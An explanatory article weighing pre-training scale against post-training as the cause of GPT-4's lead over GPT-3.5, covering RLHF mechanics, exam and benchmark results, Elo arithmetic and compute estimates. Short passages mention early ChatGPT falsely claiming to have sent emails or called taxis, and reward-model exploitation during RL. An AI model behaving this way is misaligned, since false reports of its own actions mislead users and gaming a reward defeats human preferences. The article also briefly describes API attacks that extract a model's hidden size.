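# Does post-training or scale explain the quality gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4?

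## How are chat models trained, and what is disputed about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4?

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are large language models, which are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A version of GPT-3.5 ran the chatbot ChatGPT when it opened to the public in November 2022, and OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Most people who tried both found GPT-4 clearly better, though not in every exchange. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 launch post that the difference "can be subtle" in casual conversation but comes out once a task is complex enough.

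GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both went through two kinds of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. In post-training, people teach the resulting model to answer requests in ways they like. The dispute is over which kind of training made GPT-4 better. It is hard to settle because both changed between the two models and OpenAI published little about either change.

### Pre-training

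A pre-training run cuts its text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position the model takes all the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then compares that prediction with the token that actually follows. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the quantity to minimise, the loss, is

$$L(\phi) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\phi(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

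where $\phi$ stands for the model's parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. If the model gave the true next token a probability of one half, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at a probability of one in a hundred it adds 4.6. An optimiser changes the parameters slightly to bring the total down, then moves on to more text. The product is a base model.

This procedure does not label text as good or bad. OpenAI described GPT-4's training data as including correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems, strong and weak reasoning, and statements that contradict each other. A model that predicts all of this well must be able to continue both the good text and the bad. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the creation of ChatGPT, said in a 2024 interview (Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*) that a base model can take on any number of personas and generate anything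 that looks like a page from the web.

A base model continues a question as if it were the opening of a document. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of the older GPT-3 model with post-training, and compared its output with that of plain GPT-3. In its example, both models were given a prompt to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 wrote four more requests of the same kind, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT wrote one sentence about people who went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back for everyone to see.

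GPT-3's output is a reasonable continuation if the prompt came from a list of exercises, but it doesn't show whether GPT-3 could have explained the moon landing. Users of base models got around this problem with few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples before the real question so that an answer becomes the likely continuation. The GPT-4 base model had the same limitation, and OpenAI wrote that it needs prompt engineering "to even know that it should answer the questions". Outside experts who tested GPT-4 for dangerous behaviour found the base model so awkward to work with that the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's safety document for the release, compares two fine-tuned versions instead.

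### Post-training

OpenAI described its training procedure most fully for InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3 and used a screening test to choose a team of about 40 contractors.

OpenAI began with instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers and the contractors themselves. The model then trained on these pairs much as it had in pre-training, except that it now learned to predict the contractors' answers. OpenAI made 16 passes over the data, far too many by the usual standard, since the model's predictions of held-out answers got worse after a single pass. But the extra passes kept raising the ratings people gave to its output, an early hint that predicting text and pleasing readers are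 different goals.

Written answers are slow to collect, and they show the model good responses without indicating how much worse a bad one is. The next step was therefore to collect comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked four to nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses give six pairs and nine give 36. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which puts some limit on how precisely any model can learn their preferences.

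From the pairs the team trained a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Its loss on one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response the contractor preferred, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two responses' scores into a probability that a person prefers the first. Equal scores give a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred response scores two points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13; if it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training minimizes the average loss over all the pairs in a ranking, which raises the scores of preferred responses relative to the others. The loss depends only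 on score differences, so the scale has no natural zero, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero.

The next step is reinforcement learning. The instruction-tuned model generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the PPO (proximal policy optimization) algorithm adjusts the instruction-tuned model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. This step used about 31,000 prompts and needed no new human labels, because the reward model rated the responses instead of contractors.

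It is an imperfect stand-in. A model that trains against it for long enough can find text that scores well and that people would not in fact like. To guard against this, the team charged the model for drifting away from its starting point. It maximised the average over prompts and responses of

$$r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the model in training and $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is a frozen copy of the instruction-tuned model. If training has made a response ten times as probable as it was at the start, the logarithm is 2.3, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how many points of reward that costs. Even with this penalty, scores on several public benchmarks fell. The team made up most of the loss by mixing in some ordinary next-token training on GPT-3's original data.

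OpenAI trained ChatGPT using the same procedure with small changes. According to the company's post introducing ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2022), human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the company repeated the ranking and reinforcement learning several times. OpenAI also acknowledged that ChatGPT was too wordy, partly because it had learned the trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more thorough.

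GPT-4's training included at least one more component. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes rule-based reward models, which are copies of GPT-4 that use a human-written rubric to sort responses into categories such as a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal, or disallowed content. These classifications are used in reinforcement learning to give an extra reward for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones.

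### From the test run to the release

In the two years before GPT-4's launch, OpenAI rebuilt its training software and designed a supercomputer together with Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. OpenAI called GPT-3.5 the first "test run" of the new system. The run finished in early 2022, and OpenAI fixed the bugs it exposed.

Schulman says GPT-4 finished pre-training in August 2022, which matches the date in the system card. OpenAI therefore had the GPT-4 base model about three months before it released ChatGPT to the public. It made the first fine-tuned versions with the pipeline it already used for its instruction-following models. Schulman told Patel that these versions "would occasionally give you amazing outputs" and that everyone got excited. They also hallucinated a lot (stated made-up things as fact) and sometimes produced text that Schulman called unhinged. Chat became a lower priority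 for a while. Later the team combined its instruction and chat data to get the strengths of both.

According to the launch post, OpenAI then spent six months "iteratively aligning" GPT-4, using lessons from adversarial testers and from ChatGPT. OpenAI describes an early version fine-tuned only to follow instructions and a launch version trained further to be helpful and harmless.

Schulman's recollection is the closest evidence on record of how the new base model behaved with the old post-training, and it gives some support to both explanations. People at OpenAI could already tell that the model was something special, but also that it was not ready to ship, and they spent the following months making it more reliable. This is one participant's memory from nearly two years later, and Schulman gave no numbers.

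GPT-3.5 also changed in the meantime. In its factuality tests, OpenAI compared GPT-4 with three successive versions of ChatGPT, all based on GPT-3.5. "The gap" is therefore ambiguous unless the version of GPT-3.5 is specified.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 confirms that the model is a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, that it was trained on public and licensed data, and that RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure above) came afterwards. It omits the model's size, the hardware, the training compute and how the company built the dataset, and gives no further detail on the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons, and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that competition was the main one. Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the company Nomic AI, complained that a 98-page paper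 "proudly declares" it is disclosing nothing about the training set. Outsiders have since estimated the compute, but they cannot run the experiment that would settle the argument, which is to give the GPT-4 base model GPT-3.5's post-training, or the other way round.

### Three explanations

It helps to write down what the missing experiment would measure. Let $Q(b, p)$ be the quality of a chat model with base model $b$ and post-training $p$, and let 3 and 4 stand for the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions of each. Then

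$$Q(4,4) - Q(3,3) = \underbrace{[Q(4,3) - Q(3,3)]}_{\text{new base}} + \underbrace{[Q(3,4) - Q(3,3)]}_{\text{new post-training}} + \text{interaction}$$

The interaction is what remains of the total gap after subtracting the two separate gains. It is positive if the new post-training improves the new base model more than it would have improved the old one. Disputes about GPT-4 are mostly about which of these three terms is large. The answer also depends on what $Q$ measures, because the relative sizes of the terms may differ between exam scores and users' preferences.

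#### Pre-training supplied the ability

On this view, the new base model explains almost all of the quality gap, and post-training only steers the model. OpenAI took this position when it launched GPT-4, writing that the model's capabilities "seem to come primarily from the pre-training process" and that RLHF did not improve its exam results.

Lowe and Leike had made a similar argument about InstructGPT a year earlier. They suggested that post-training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to reach by prompting. Their reason was that post-training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training, as OpenAI reported. Figures from Ouyang and colleagues are consistent with this. Reinforcement learning on the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second, kept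 up for a day.

Some of GPT-3's failures also look more like misread requests than missing ability. When the team asked it what a list in a piece of code was for, it responded with multiple-choice options. On other attempts at the same prompt, it answered the question about half the time.

A reader might fairly object that the 2% figure is suggestive but not enough to base the argument on, because compute measures the amount of arithmetic, which is a poor guide to how much a human ranking is worth.

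 Türkoğlu makes a related point: Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, notes that these figures leave out the cost of collecting the labels.

Even if the base model accounts for most of the gap, the reason may not be scale, meaning the amount of compute, parameters and data. OpenAI encouraged the scale explanation when it presented GPT-4 as a milestone in "scaling up deep learning". But a pre-training run can improve in other ways, such as by dividing the same compute differently between parameters and data. Türkoğlu gives the example of two earlier models, Gopher and Chinchilla, which used equal training compute. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and trained on more text, and it scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, against Gopher's 60.0%.

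Pre-training can also improve without more scale, for example through better or more relevant data. OpenAI included part of the training set of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, in GPT-4's pre-training mix, so part of any gain on such problems comes from the choice of data. GPT-4's pre-training also benefited from OpenAI's discovery of bugs in the GPT-3.5 run.

#### Post-training supplied what users noticed

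ChatGPT's users used a post-trained assistant rather than a base model. Post-training affects the behavior they saw, including whether the assistant followed instructions, kept to a tone, refused requests and got facts right. The best evidence that post-training can matter more than size comes from Ouyang and colleagues, who found that human feedback improved a model's helpfulness more than a hundredfold increase in parameters did. They concluded that money spent on aligning existing models went further than money spent on larger ones, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers brought.

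Schulman's second piece of evidence concerned GPT-4's improvement after its release. In the interview, Patel observed that the GPT-4 of the day had an Elo score about a hundred points above the original version. Elo scores come from votes in head-to-head comparisons between models, and a hundred-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. When Patel asked whether post-training explained the rise, Schulman said that "most of that is post-training" and credited better data, more data, and more rounds of deploying a model and learning from its use. *The Post-training Process OpenAI Used for ChatGPT* (Zhou, 2026) also credits the post-training pipeline with ChatGPT's improvement over GPT-3.

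None of this evidence directly compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. The InstructGPT result compares a model that had post-training with one that had none, but the GPT-3.5 behind ChatGPT had already been through the whole procedure. The question for GPT-4 is therefore how much better post-training adds to a model that already has good post-training. Schulman's hundred points are more relevant because they come from improvements to a model that already had RLHF, but those improvements came after GPT-4's launch. They show that post-training could still improve such a model, but not how much of that improvement OpenAI had achieved by March 2023.

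#### A better base model made post-training pay more

The remaining possibility is that the interaction term is large, in which case asking for each stage's separate share makes little sense. OpenAI's results on TruthfulQA are an example. This benchmark tests whether models avoid popular falsehoods, such as "you can't teach an old dog new tricks". The GPT-4 base model did only slightly better on it than GPT-3.5. After RLHF the gap was large, although OpenAI wrote that it had applied "the same process we used with GPT‑3.5".

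Schulman gave Patel a reason to expect this. With enough data you can get a weak model to do almost anything, but each skill takes a lot of effort, while a stronger model may do the right thing with little or no training on it. Schulman also recalled that early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called a taxi. Roughly 30 examples of the model explaining what it could not do were enough to fix the problem, even for abilities that the examples never mentioned.

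That story shows a chat model generalising well from little data. It does not compare a strong base model with a weak one, so most of the evidence has to come from the TruthfulQA result, which has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI did not check whether TruthfulQA questions were in the RLHF data. Second, "the same process" need not mean the same data, since OpenAI used data from earlier models, including ChatGPT, to train GPT-4 to hallucinate less. Some of what looks like a stronger base model learning more from post-training may therefore be the effect of better post-training data.

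## How large was the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4?

The size of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varies a lot with the measure. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored higher than about 90% of human candidates and GPT-3.5 higher than about 10%. When people compared the two models' answers to ordinary prompts without knowing which was which, they preferred GPT-4's about seven times in ten. Both results are for the finished chat models.

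### Exams

OpenAI tested both models on many exams written for people, mostly recent public exams and purchased practice tests. The GPT-3.5 results came from a standard version of ChatGPT, and almost all the GPT-4 results came from versions from the last weeks before launch. Only GPT-4 could take images as input, so its text-only scores make the fairer comparison.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 (text only) |
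| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213 of 400 (about 10th percentile) | 298 of 400 (about 90th) |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 149 (about 40th) | 161 (about 83rd) |
| SAT Math | 590 of 800 (about 70th) | 690 of 800 (about 89th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| AP Chemistry | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| AP Art History | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GRE Writing (graduate admission) | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
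| AP English Language | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The AP (Advanced Placement) exams come at the end of advanced courses in American high schools.

The gap on the bar exam looks larger in percentiles than in raw scores. GPT-4 scored 85 points more than GPT-3.5, a 40% increase, but most candidates score within a fairly narrow band, so this was enough to overtake about 80% of them. Images also explain part of the gap on some exams. GPT-4 got a 5 in both AP Microeconomics and AP US History with images, but a 4 in both without them, the same as GPT-3.5.

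On AP Art History there was no gap because GPT-3.5 already had the top grade. GPT-4 also got no better a grade on any of the three writing exams, which is more surprising because both models had plenty of room to improve. This is fairly weak evidence that its essays were no better, though. OpenAI generated each free-response answer only once, one or two contractors graded each essay, and the final scales are coarse enough to hide a modest improvement.

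Some of the exam questions were also in GPT-4's training data, so OpenAI rescored each exam without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

### Factual accuracy

OpenAI also ran nine internal tests of factual accuracy, with questions designed to make models give wrong answers. A model's score was the share of its answers that agreed with an ideal human response. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5.

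The launch post describes GPT-4's score on these tests as "40% higher" than GPT-3.5's. This is consistent with a 19-point gap if the 40% is relative, since 19 is 40% of 47.5. GPT-3.5 would then have answered about 47.5% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 about 66.5%.

The tests are private, and OpenAI did not explain how it chose the questions. If it chose questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, the results would exaggerate the gap.

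### Blind comparisons

OpenAI also ran a preference test, because most of what people ask a chatbot has no single right answer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered 5,214 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT or to OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use the models. Human labelers saw each pair of responses in random order, without knowing which model had written which, and judged which one the user would have wanted. They preferred GPT-4's response on 70.2% of the prompts.

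With a sample this size, chance would move the result by only about one percentage point either way. The choice of prompts probably affected it more. OpenAI filtered out sensitive material, very common prompts, and short ones such as "Hello, ChatGPT!". Two competent models usually answer a greeting about equally well, so removing greetings probably raised GPT-4's share.

To compare this result with public leaderboards, it helps to convert it to an Elo difference. If one model leads another by $D$ Elo points, its expected win rate is

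$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D = 400 \log_{10} \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For OpenAI's test this gives

$$D = 400 \times \log_{10}\frac{0.702}{0.298} \approx 149$$

This calculation assumes that every prompt was a win for one model or the other. OpenAI did not report how many ties there were, or whether labelers could declare one. Suppose 10% of the comparisons were ties. If OpenAI counted them as prompts where GPT-4 was not preferred, GPT-3.5 would have won only 19.8%, and GPT-4's lead would be 220 points with the ties dropped, or 193 with each tie counted as half a win. If OpenAI instead dropped the ties before calculating 70.2%, counting them as half-wins would lower the lead to about 132.

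### Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench

The best-known public comparison came from LMSYS, a research group based largely at UC Berkeley. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng et al., 2023) introduced a website in spring 2023 where visitors type a prompt, get answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one before the site reveals the models' names. LMSYS turns the votes into Elo scores.

LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (May 2023) gave GPT-4 a score of 1274 and GPT-3.5-turbo, the API version of GPT-3.5, a score of 1155. That 119-point lead implies an expected win rate of 66%. But GPT-4 won 79% of their direct matches, excluding ties, which is equivalent to a lead of about 230 points.

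Ties explain part of the difference, since Elo counts a tie as half a win, but they could explain all of it only if about 43% of the direct matches were ties. A model's Elo score is also a single number fitted to its results against every opponent, so it won't reproduce the results of each pairing exactly. There may also have been few direct matches, as GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude had only 66 untied matches in the same data.

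The lead was smaller in later updates. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) reported a lead of 97 points in June. In December, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) listed the June version of GPT-4 at 1153 and the June version of GPT-3.5-turbo at 1112. That 41-point lead implies that GPT-4 would win only 56% of the time. The newer GPT-4 Turbo was 105 points ahead of the same GPT-3.5-turbo. LMSYS changed its rating system in the December update, so the drop from 97 to 41 doesn't necessarily mean that the models had become that much closer.

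*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes LMSYS's other test, MT-Bench, which has a fixed set of 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, reasoning, maths and coding. Each question has a follow-up. For example, one asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades every answer out of 10, including its own, and a model's score is the average over all 160 answers. GPT-4 scored 8.99 and GPT-3.5 scored 7.94.

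GPT-4 grades its own answers on MT-Bench, which could bias the results. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, but they had too little data to tell whether this was favoritism. When GPT-4 and a human expert both picked a winner, they agreed 85% of the time, slightly more often than two human experts did (81%). GPT-4's lead on MT-Bench is therefore probably real, but its exact size is less certain.

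### How the gap depends on difficulty

On MT-Bench, the gap also grew within a conversation. On the first questions, GPT-4 scored 8.96 and GPT-3.5 scored 8.08, a difference of 0.88. On the follow-ups, which LMSYS designed to be challenging, GPT-4 scored 9.03 and GPT-3.5 fell to 7.81, a difference of 1.22.

OpenAI's exam results include two subjects tested at increasing levels of difficulty: the theory part of sommelier (wine expert) qualifications and programming problems from the practice site Leetcode.

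| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Introductory Sommelier | 80% | 92% | 12 |
| Certified Sommelier | 58% | 86% | 28 |
| Advanced Sommelier | 46% | 77% | 31 |
| Leetcode, easy | 12 of 41 | 31 of 41 | 46 |
| Leetcode, medium | 8 of 80 | 21 of 80 | 16 |
| Leetcode, hard | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 | 7 |

On the wine exams, the gap in scores between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more than doubles from the introductory level to the advanced level. This is partly because both models score high at the introductory level (80% and 92%), which leaves little room for a gap. The ratio of their mistakes varies much less, with GPT-3.5 making between 2.3 and 3 times as many as GPT-4 at every level.

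The gap on Leetcode problems shrinks as the problems get harder, because even the "easy" ones were hard for GPT-3.5 and both models failed almost all of the hard ones. The gap in percentage points is therefore largest on tasks that GPT-4 can usually do and GPT-3.5 usually can't, and small on tasks that are too hard for both.

The same effect appears in MT-Bench's results by category. Averaged over all opponents, GPT-4's win rate was 56.3% in coding and GPT-3.5's was 55.0%, but on science and engineering questions the rates were 76.6% and 52.8%. Zheng and colleagues attribute the near-tie in coding to both models failing some of the hard questions. GPT-4 was still clearly better in direct comparisons between the two models and when each answer was graded on its own.

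Few everyday prompts are too hard for both models, and many are easy for both. The best evidence on the easy ones comes from *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), which describes a collection of a million chatbot conversations. The researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo score Arena prompts from 1 to 10 on how well they would test a model's problem-solving, creativity and truthfulness. They then examined users' votes between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo on 50 prompts that scored above 8 and 50 that scored below 2. GPT-4 won 52% of the time on the high-scoring prompts and 22% on the low-scoring ones.

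Users could also declare a tie, so the 22% does not mean that GPT-3.5-turbo won the other 78%. The samples are small, but a difference of 30 percentage points is about three times what chance would typically produce. A prompt's score doesn't quite measure difficulty. One of the paper's examples of a challenging prompt is a request to explain gravity to a 10-year-old, which a person might call easy. A good answer to such a prompt draws on several skills at once, which leaves more room for one answer to be better than another.

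This helps explain why people who used both models came away with such different impressions. OpenAI's remark that the difference "can be subtle" was about casual conversation, where many prompts are of the low-scoring kind. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, recalled a similar experience at a hackathon where people were trying to find prompts on which GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5. Such prompts existed, but "clear and concrete 'slam dunk' examples were difficult to find" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*). Karpathy was recalling this two years later, while arguing that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 felt much the same.

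A commenter on Mowshowitz's *On GPT-4.5* (2025) disagreed with the comparison, writing that people in 2023 easily found clear wins for GPT-4 if they looked for obscure or tricky cases. The commenter had posted some puzzle-like questions at the time that GPT-3.5 failed and GPT-4 got right, and had found GPT-4 "harder to trick" and better informed about little-known subjects. Someone who never asked such questions could have used both models without noticing much difference.

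## How much stronger was GPT-4 before any human feedback?

GPT-4 had a large lead over GPT-3.5 in benchmark scores before it received any human feedback. The GPT-4 base model, which had no instruction tuning or RLHF, beat GPT-3.5 on all seven benchmarks that OpenAI reported for it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the base model scored 86.4% and GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%.

### The base model's scores

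A base model needs some sign of what kind of answer to give, so OpenAI used few-shot prompting. For MMLU, it put five solved questions before the test question, listed the possible answers and asked for the letter of the correct one.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 base model | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 57 academic and professional subjects | 70.0% | 86.4% | 16.4 |
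| HellaSwag | Common sense about everyday events | 85.5% | 95.3% | 9.8 |
| ARC | Grade-school science, harder questions | 85.2% | 96.3% | 11.1 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 81.6% | 87.5% | 5.9 |
| HumanEval | Writing short Python functions | 48.1% | 67.0% | 18.9 |
| DROP | Reading comprehension with arithmetic | 64.1 | 80.9 | 16.8 |
| GSM-8K | Grade-school maths problems | 57.1% | 92.0% | 34.9 |

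The DROP figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the right one. HumanEval is the only benchmark without worked examples. Each problem gives the start of a function and a description of what it should do, so the natural continuation is the rest of the code.

GPT-3.5 was a respectable model for its time. On four of the seven benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC and GSM-8K), it scored within two points of the best few-shot result from any language model outside OpenAI.

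GSM-8K shows the largest gap, 35 points, but is also the least fair comparison. OpenAI included part of the GSM-8K training set in GPT-4's pre-training data, along with training problems from a harder collection called MATH, so GPT-4 had already trained on similar questions. OpenAI also gave GPT-4 chain-of-thought examples, which work through a problem in steps before stating the answer, but lists none for GPT-3.5. Either difference could account for a good part of the gap. On the other benchmarks, the gaps range from about 6 to 19 points.

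Test questions can also leak into training data by accident. OpenAI checked for this on every benchmark it reported, and dropped BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, after finding parts of it in the training set.

OpenAI's table labels the other model only "GPT-3.5", without specifying whether it was a base model or a post-trained one. If it was a base model, the whole gap comes from pre-training. If it was post-trained, the table compares an untuned GPT-4 with a tuned GPT-3.5, and tuning can raise or lower benchmark scores. Ouyang and colleagues saw several scores fall when they applied RLHF to GPT-3, although they recovered most of the loss. A similar drop in GPT-3.5's scores might explain a few points of GPT-4's lead, but probably not the 16-point lead on MMLU.

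The MMLU gap is also larger than it looks, because the test has a ceiling well below 100%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, around 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% must involve some kind of cheating. GPT-3.5 fell 23.5 points short of a 93.5% ceiling, and the GPT-4 base model fell about 7 points short. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 90.2%, only about four points more than the GPT-4 base model.

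OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on machine translations of MMLU. In most of the languages, including Latvian, Welsh and Swahili, GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 did in English. This breadth is more likely to come from pre-training on a very large body of text than from human feedback, since a few tens of thousands of ranked prompts can't teach a model Welsh.

All of these scores measure what a model can do with a carefully written prompt, but ChatGPT users seldom wrote out five worked examples before asking a question. The scores are therefore good evidence of GPT-4's underlying ability, and weaker evidence of how much better it would have been in ordinary conversation.

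### Forecasting GPT-4 from smaller models

If pre-training supplied the ability, scale may be the reason. OpenAI's best evidence for scale is two forecasts it made before GPT-4 finished training.

Shortly after the run began, OpenAI predicted the loss that GPT-4 would end with. It did so by training much smaller models using the same methodology, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitting a curve to their results:

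$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

Here $C$ is training compute and $L$ is the final loss. The constant $c$ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Even a perfect model could not predict which of two equally good variable names a programmer will type next. The other term, $aC^b$, shrinks as compute grows, so $b$ is negative.

If $b = -0.05$, for example, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible part of the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, and ten thousand times the compute multiplies it by about 0.63. Each tenfold increase reduces it by the same proportion, so researchers can use a few small runs to help predict the loss of a much larger one.

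OpenAI measured the loss on code from its internal codebase, which it had kept out of the training set. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the prediction.

Loss is hard to interpret by itself, so OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, this time from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that produce working code. OpenAI found that, for a set of problems $P$, the average logarithm of the pass rate roughly followed

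$$-\mathbb{E}_P\big[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))\big] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

where $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants. Suppose the left-hand side is 1.5 for a small model, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 22%. If $k$ is 0.1, a thousandfold increase in compute halves that 1.5 to 0.75, and the typical pass rate rises to 47%.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training ended. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as accurate for most of the others, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The method only works on problems that every model solves at least once in a large number of attempts, because a very low pass rate is almost impossible to measure, so it can't forecast when a model will first solve a problem that all the smaller models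 fail.

Some abilities don't change smoothly as models grow. In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, even when the outcome went the other way. Larger models had been doing worse on this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

These forecasts show that compute predicts loss and some coding ability when the training recipe stays the same. They don't compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, whose training run had bugs that OpenAI later fixed. GPT-3.5 may lie on a different curve, with its own values of $a$, $b$ and $c$. If so, some of GPT-4's advantage came from being on a better curve, and the rest came from more compute.

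### How much compute each model used

Outsiders have had to estimate the training compute of both models. The usual rule for a Transformer is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic again, which brings the total to six operations.

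GPT-3 is a good test of the rule, because OpenAI did publish its details. It had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens:

$$6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.15 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

A FLOP here is a single arithmetic operation. The 3,640 petaflop/s-days that Ouyang and colleagues gave for GPT-3's pre-training come to $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, so the rule works well.

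For GPT-4 the inputs are much shakier. In July 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published what it said were the model's specifications, which OpenAI has never confirmed. They describe a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. About 280 billion parameters were active for any one token, and the model trained on about 13 trillion tokens. Only the active parameters do any arithmetic, so

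$$6 \times (2.8 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.3 \times 10^{13}) \approx 2.2 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, similarly estimates that GPT-4 took about $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train. Its estimate for GPT-3.5 is about $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The agreement on GPT-4 is only weak evidence that the figure is right, because everyone who estimates its compute relies on the same few leaks and hints. Either figure could plausibly be off by a factor of two, and the one for GPT-3.5 is less certain.

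If the two estimates are right, GPT-4 used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.5. If both were off by a factor of two in opposite directions, the ratio could be as low as 2 or as high as 32. Scale very likely increased, but the size of the increase is uncertain enough to matter for the argument.

The comparison also depends on which GPT-3.5 we mean. Two studies from 2024 used only the outputs of gpt-3.5-turbo, the API version, to learn about its size. Their method relies on the last step of a language model, which turns an internal list of numbers (the hidden state) into a score for each of the roughly 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, all the model's possible outputs lie in a 4,096-dimensional space, however large the vocabulary is. Someone who collects enough outputs can count the dimensions.

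In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo has a hidden state of about 4,096 numbers. Most open models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, so they suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo was a similar size. If it was a mixture of experts, though, the total could be much larger. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used a related attack to recover the model's exact width but withheld the number.

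A 7-billion-parameter model is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's compute figure. By the $6ND$ rule, it would have needed about 62 trillion training tokens to use $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, several times the leaked token count for GPT-4. More likely, gpt-3.5-turbo was a different and smaller model than the original GPT-3.5. OpenAI launched it in March 2023 at a tenth of the price of its existing GPT-3.5 models, which also suggests it was smaller.

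Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared GPT-4 with gpt-3.5-turbo. If gpt-3.5-turbo really was that small, the two models differed in scale by far more than a factor of eight, and GPT-4's lead there is weaker evidence about the improvement from the original GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

### How well the base models predict code

Better evidence on the two base models appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI released figures for how well its base models predict code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) makes a general case for the measure, arguing that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict a very large body of data. OpenAI took a similar view of GPT-4 in 2023.

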